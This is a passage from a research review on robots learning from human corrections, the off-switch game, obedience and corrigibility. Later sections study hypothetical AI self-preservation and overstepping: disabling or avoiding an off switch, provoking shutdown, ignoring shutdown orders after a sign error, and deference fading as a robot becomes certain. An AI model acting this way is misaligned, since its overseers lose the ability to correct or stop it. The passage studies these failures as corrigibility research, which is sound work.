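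| Measure | Less competent robot | More competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Planned failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Planned successes that people corrected | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Uncorrected attempts that were planned failures | 4.1% | 7.1% |

These figures are inconsistent. The less competent robot planned 48 failures and 16 successes. A person who missed 11.3 percent of the failures would leave about five uncorrected, along with at most 16 successes, so roughly a quarter of the uncorrected attempts should have been failures. The paper reports 4.1 percent. If the column headings are swapped, the first two rows imply about 8.5 percent for the less competent robot and 3.7 percent for the more competent one, close to the reported 7.1 and 4.1. The two labels may therefore have been reversed in the analysis, although confirming this would require the raw data. If they were, the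 rates support the researchers' original hypothesis that people overlook a trusted robot's mistakes and interfere needlessly with an unreliable one. The timing result might also be reversed.

On either reading, people's readiness to intervene depends on the robot's past behavior as well as its current behavior. Missed corrections do limited harm to the 2017 method, which learns only when someone pushes the robot, but they would mislead a robot that treats the absence of a push as approval. Unnecessary corrections are a bigger problem for the 2017 method because it changes the weights after every push.

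The third assumption fit the data better, since more effort went with more precise corrections in every condition, although the correlation was weak. For the less competent robot, it was weaker when the motion was legible than when it was predictable (p = 0.0075). These results give some support for including effort in the model, but little reason to assume that a hard push is a precise one.

### What timing adds to direction

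In 2026, Wang and Fitzgerald used 876 corrections from this line of work to study what a robot can learn from the moment of intervention. They report 120 participants, although the 2025 study they cite as their source reports 60. They treat a correction as a local preference, meaning that the corrected motion only has to be better than what the robot was about to do, not the best available.

Wang and Fitzgerald draw one set of comparisons from the direction of a correction. They match points along the corrected motion with points along the robot's abandoned plan, and assume that the person values each corrected point more highly. They call these comparisons timestep preferences. They draw a second set from the correction's timing, comparing the states before the person intervened. In the version that worked best, they assume that the person values each of these states less than the one before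 it. The robot can learn from this second set which parts of its behavior were becoming unacceptable, which it can't learn from the corrected motion alone.

The researchers tested whether the learned values could identify where the person wanted the object to go. They measured error by KL divergence, which is zero when the robot's distribution over possible goals matches a target distribution centered on the true goal. With timestep preferences, the error was 1.574 for a linear value model and 0.073 for a nonlinear one (a small neural network). With timing alone, the errors were 2.095 and 0.159, so the nonlinear model came close to the goal even without data on where the person moved the arm.

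The gap between linear and nonlinear models is a reason for caution about weighted sums of features, which the 2017 method relies on. It does not directly refute that method, because Wang and Fitzgerald used general features of motion, such as smoothness and progress toward a goal, while Bajcsy and colleagues used features chosen for the task. Wang and Fitzgerald also trained their models to assign high probability to the true goal, so the values did not come from corrections alone.

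Timing was more useful for predicting when a person would intervene. In the forecasting setup the researchers adopted, the average error was 0.94 seconds with timing and 1.18 seconds with timestep preferences. A model that combined direction and timing did well on both tasks, but it was not significantly better than direction alone at finding the goal or than timing alone at forecasting. Nobody has yet used these values to steer a robot, so it is unknown whether people would need to make fewer corrections.

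### Learning without copying the corrected motion

Two other papers from 2026 move further from imitating the corrected motion. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) have the person change the scene instead of the robot's path. The robot repeats the same motion in extended reality while the person moves virtual objects until the motion becomes acceptable. Because the robot's motion stays the same, the moved object is the only possible explanation for the edit, and there is no corrected motion to copy.

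One experiment used a laptop that the robot should avoid and a cup beside it that did not matter. When the examples consisted of arm movements, none of the models could identify which object the robot should avoid. When the examples moved the laptop and left the cup in place, a model built around the gripper's position relative to each object learned roughly the right feature. Two models that were more flexible learned to avoid too wide an area. The researchers made all the examples themselves, so it is unclear whether ordinary users would think to teach a robot this way. In a real kitchen, someone who moves a laptop out of the way may only want to protect it rather than teach the robot.

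In *When, Where, and What to Correct*, Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026) start with a robot that has learned a task from demonstrations but fails at the precise final steps. A person watches eight to ten attempts and adjusts the arm with a handheld controller rather than by pushing it. The robot uses the states just before each adjustment to learn when to depart from its original policy, and the adjustments themselves to learn which two or three combinations of joint movements to explore. It then practices by itself, and a reward for completing the task determines which movements it adopts. The original policy stays unchanged and controls the robot the rest of the time.

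The researchers tested three tasks on a real robot, with twelve attempts at each task per method. The original policy succeeded in 12 of 36 attempts, the new method in 27, and a robot that had learned to copy the person's adjustments in 11. The comparison is not entirely fair to the copying robot, because it could adjust all seven joints freely and had no extra practice. The researchers also trained a copying model restricted to the same combinations of movements as the new method. It made much larger adjustments than the new method, but they did not report how often it succeeded.

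Singh and colleagues' method depends on a task reward that someone has already specified. This suits a task like stacking cups, where success is easy to check. A robot using it would not learn how low the owner wants the mug, which is the kind of preference Bajcsy and colleagues set out to learn from a push.

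## Why a robot should accept correction: the off-switch game and corrigibility

Pushing a robot's arm and pressing its off switch are similar because in both cases someone sees what the robot is doing and steps in to change it. Bajcsy and colleagues did not discuss shutdown in their 2017 paper, but Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) made the similarity precise in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. Dragan also co-wrote the 2017 paper and the paper on the off-switch game, a model of when a robot has a reason to leave its off switch working.

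### A push and a shutdown as choices

Jeon and colleagues treat what a person does to a robot as a noisily rational choice. To interpret that choice, the robot needs to know what options the person had and which trajectory each option stands for. The table gives their entries for corrections and the off switch. Here r is a trajectory's reward, β is the rationality factor, Δq is the displacement of the arm, and ξ_off is the trajectory in which the robot follows its plan up to the present and then stays still.

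| Behavior | Options | Trajectory each option stands for | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Any displacement Δq | ξ_R + A⁻¹Δq | ∝ exp(β·r(ξ_R + A⁻¹Δq)) |
| Off | Press the switch, or do nothing | Press: ξ_off. Do nothing: ξ_R | Press: exp(β·r(ξ_off)) / [exp(β·r(ξ_off)) + exp(β·r(ξ_R))] |

The correction row is essentially the 2017 model without its penalty for effort. The off row compares only two trajectories, so when someone presses the off switch, the robot learns that stopping is probably better than carrying on, but not what it should have done instead.

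Suppose β is 1 and stopping is worth 0. The person presses the switch with probability 0.88 if finishing the plan is worth −2, and 0.12 if it is worth +2. A press therefore multiplies the odds that the plan is worth −2 rather than +2 by about 7. Leaving the switch alone shifts the odds by the same factor in the other direction, so this robot, unlike the 2017 one, also learns from inaction.

When a person can either push a robot or switch it off, Jeon and colleagues treat the choice between the two as further evidence about the robot's objective. They simulated a robot crossing a grid toward a goal, with lava in the way. In one layout, every available push would have sent the robot through lava, so the sensible choice was to switch it off. A robot that took into account that the person could have pushed it instead became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the switch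 press. In another layout, a push could fix the path, and the person's decision not to use the switch was evidence that reaching the goal mattered.

This extra inference lowered regret when the simulated person chose sensibly between pushing the robot and switching it off. A robot that assumed the choice was deliberate did badly when the person chose at random. A real person who panics may likewise hit the switch without considering whether a push would be enough.

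### The off-switch game

A robot can learn from a press only if the switch still works. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would have a reason to keep it working. In their model, the robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U. The robot wants to maximize it but has only a probability distribution over its value. It can do one of three things:

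- act immediately, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- announce the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off

Acting immediately stands for any way of bypassing the person, such as disabling the switch.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting immediately yields 4 on average. If the robot waits and the person always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only if it is good, which yields 7 on average. The robot gains an average of 3 by waiting, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

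The main theorem generalizes this example. If the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether U is positive or negative. The same reasoning shows that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

Real people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly at rate e, waiting yields 7 − 10e, because each mistake either misses a gain of 10 or allows a loss of 10. Waiting beats acting only while e is below 0.3, which is also the robot's probability of being wrong about the action. A robot 95 percent sure of the action would defer only to someone who erred less than 5 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

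They also derived a formula for the case in which the robot's belief about U is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next-best option is

Δ = σ²·E[s] − |μ|·P(C)

Here s is the rate at which the person's probability of allowing the action increases with U, so it measures how well their decisions track their interests. P(C) is the probability that they overrule the robot's best guess. If the person pressed the switch at random, s would be zero and the robot would gain nothing by waiting, because being switched off would be no evidence about U.

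### Why the 2017 robot yields

This formula also shows that the analogy between a push and an off switch fails when the robot keeps only a point estimate. Such a robot behaves as though σ² were zero, so the first term disappears and the second can only count against waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot certain of U has a reason to wait only if the person is perfectly rational. The 2017 robot has a point estimate and assumes that the person is noisily rational, so it would have no incentive to defer in the off-switch game.

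The robot yields to a push because the designer made its impedance controller compliant enough for a person to move the arm, and the robot cannot change that setting. It learns from the push but does not value being corrected. Neither paper states this conclusion, which is an inference from the two together. If the robot could choose its own stiffness, it might have a reason to resist, because its estimate already defines the best path and a mistaken push would move the arm away from it. The penalty on the person's effort could instead give it a reason to yield.

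Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, tested whether a robot still defers to a person after discarding its uncertainty about what the person values. In each of 1,000 simulations, the robot learned the person's values from 30 noisy preferences, then decided whether to defer. The robot that kept only a single best guess (the MAP estimate) never deferred, whereas robots that kept an approximate probability distribution sometimes did. They also proved that if consulting the person carries any penalty, a robot without uncertainty will not defer even to a perfectly rational person.

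Losey and O'Malley's 2018 robot did keep track of its uncertainty, which could in principle give it a reason to wait.

### Obedience and performance

In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is given. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that learns the reward weights from the same orders it may disobey. At each step, the person orders an action, and the robot updates its estimate of the weights and takes the action that looks best. Its obedience is the probability that it takes the ordered action.

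A robot that obeys every order can do no better than the person giving the orders. Milli and colleagues proved that with a correct model, a robot that uses the mean of its posterior distribution does at least as well as an obedient one. This robot always obeys only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise it eventually follows only the optimal orders. When the person is less rational, the robot gains more in the long run but learns more slowly, because the orders are weaker evidence.

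A robot that estimates the weights in a person's objective by maximum likelihood, without a prior, will obey a noisily rational person's first order as long as some set of weights would make that order the best one. A robot that uses a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate may ignore the order, even when a robot that used the posterior mean would obey, because the prior can outweigh a single piece of evidence.

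The 2017 update can produce the same result. Suppose the robot starts with a weight of 0.5 on height, and the owner's push lowers the height count by 0.3. With α = 1, the new weight is 0.2, which is positive, so the robot still prefers a high path to a low one of the same length. Removing the prior would leave the weights unbounded. Milli and colleagues had this problem with the maximum likelihood estimate and solved it by capping the size of the weights.

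They then simulated robots with the wrong list of features, using maximum likelihood estimates. Robots that lacked relevant features were less obedient than they would have been with the right list, and they sometimes did worse than if they had simply obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient and still eventually reached the best possible performance. A likely explanation is that when a feature is missing, no set of weights fits the person's orders well, so the robot treats some of them as mistakes. Extra features make it easier to find weights that fit.

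Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few. This advice is in some tension with Bobu and colleagues' 2020 finding that extra features make a robot more likely to explain a demonstration by something the person didn't care about. A robot with many features may obey the current order for the wrong reason, then generalize badly until it has seen many more orders.

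Milli and colleagues also proposed a test for missing features. The robot always obeys its first ten orders, and checks whether, under its model, it would have obeyed each one if that order had come first. If it would have refused too many, the robot concludes that its list of features is probably incomplete and continues to obey. Bobu and colleagues use their confidence estimate to detect a similar mismatch, but their robot responds by learning less from the push.

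### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, wanted something stronger than a robot that obeys when it expects the person to be right. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the incentives that rational agents usually have to resist. At a minimum, a corrigible system:

- tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off
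- does not manipulate or deceive its programmers
- repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the problem
- preserves people's ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds

It is hard to get this behavior just by rewarding a system for shutting down when someone presses a button. Soares and colleagues proved that the system can have an incentive to prevent the press if the reward is too low, and to cause it if the reward is too high, perhaps by doing something harmful so that people will want to stop it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates a more general theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under his assumptions about rational preferences, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button is not pressed will reliably prevent the press, and one with the opposite preference will cause it.

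In the off-switch game, the robot has a reason to allow shutdown because it values the information in the person's decision. But Soares and colleagues had already argued that uncertainty about the objective would not be enough to make a system accept correction. In their example, programmers build a system to maximize people's internal satisfaction and assume that they can correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The system is uncertain about what satisfies people, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist being turned off when people tried to stop it from drugging them, because it isn't uncertain about whether satisfaction is the right goal.

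A related objection is that deference fades as the robot learns. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) attributes it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was responding to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, the developers of the off-switch game. A LessWrong page on fully updated deference sets out the argument. We might tell an AI system to let us shut it down because we know something about its objective that it doesn't. But the system could do even better by learning that information from us, and it would then have no further reason to defer.

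In the numerical example, a robot that becomes 99 percent sure that the action is good will defer only to a person who errs less than 1 percent of the time. Losey and O'Malley's filter would make a robot more certain in this way as corrections accumulate.

Defenders of the approach reply that a robot that has learned what people want will overrule them only when they are mistaken. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a person may know something about the world that the robot does not. Even a robot that knew someone's preferences perfectly might therefore be unsure whether an action would turn out well, which would give it a reason to wait.

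The harder case is a robot that has become certain of the wrong thing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the family of models that includes the off-switch game. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which. In 10 percent of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the person orders, even if the order is to shut down.

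This leads to the loss of 50 in 5 percent of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The other cases yield at most 2 each, so the average is negative whatever the person does. If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the person can achieve an average of 0.9. That gain disappears if the robot finds a route that avoids the point where the person can switch it off.

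The earlier theorems do not cover this example because they assume that the robot draws correct conclusions from what it observes. With the sign error, more evidence about the person will not correct the robot's beliefs. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on one small, verified module rather than on an error-free prior and reward function.

By this standard, it looks less worrying that the 2017 robot has no incentive to defer. Its arm gives way under a person's hand no matter how wrong its reward weights are. It also plans as though nobody will push it, so it has no reason to keep out of reach to avoid correction. These properties come from a simple controller and a planning shortcut, and they might not hold for a robot that could anticipate pushes and plan around them.

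Defenders of CIRL accept that a robot with a wrong model may fail to defer to people, but they point out that any method can fail if someone implements it badly. They also doubt that strict corrigibility is always desirable, since a robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be too tiresome to use. Milli and colleagues think that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should choose approximations that err on the side of obedience.

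### Later models

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and finds that the robot may do better by sometimes acting without waiting for the person, even if the person is perfectly rational. In one example, an assistant writes code to delete files. It knows which version of the operating system the code suits, but only the person knows which version the computer runs. Always waiting yields an average reward of 1, while the best policy yields 1.75. Under the best policy, the assistant runs code for the older version without asking, because at worst the code fails harmlessly. Giving the person more information can even make the assistant defer less.

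Other researchers have tried to make deference independent of uncertainty. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2026) gives an agent a separate utility for deference, weighted so heavily that no task reward can outweigh the loss from failing to wait. The lower priorities, in descending order, are keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. In the one-step game, this agent always waits, however sure it is. Nayebi also proved that corrigibility does not guarantee a benefit to people, who still have to switch the agent off when its action would do harm.

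*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) similarly gives a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task. Thornley has suggested an agent with no preference between shorter and longer trajectories. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that such an agent would not need to be uncertain about its objective.

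Always waiting can lower the payoff, as the file-deletion example shows, but the loss depends on what the assistant can communicate. Nayebi's variant of the game allows messages. If the assistant truthfully reported which version its code suited, the person could make the right decision every time, and always waiting would yield a payoff of 2, more than the best policy without messages.
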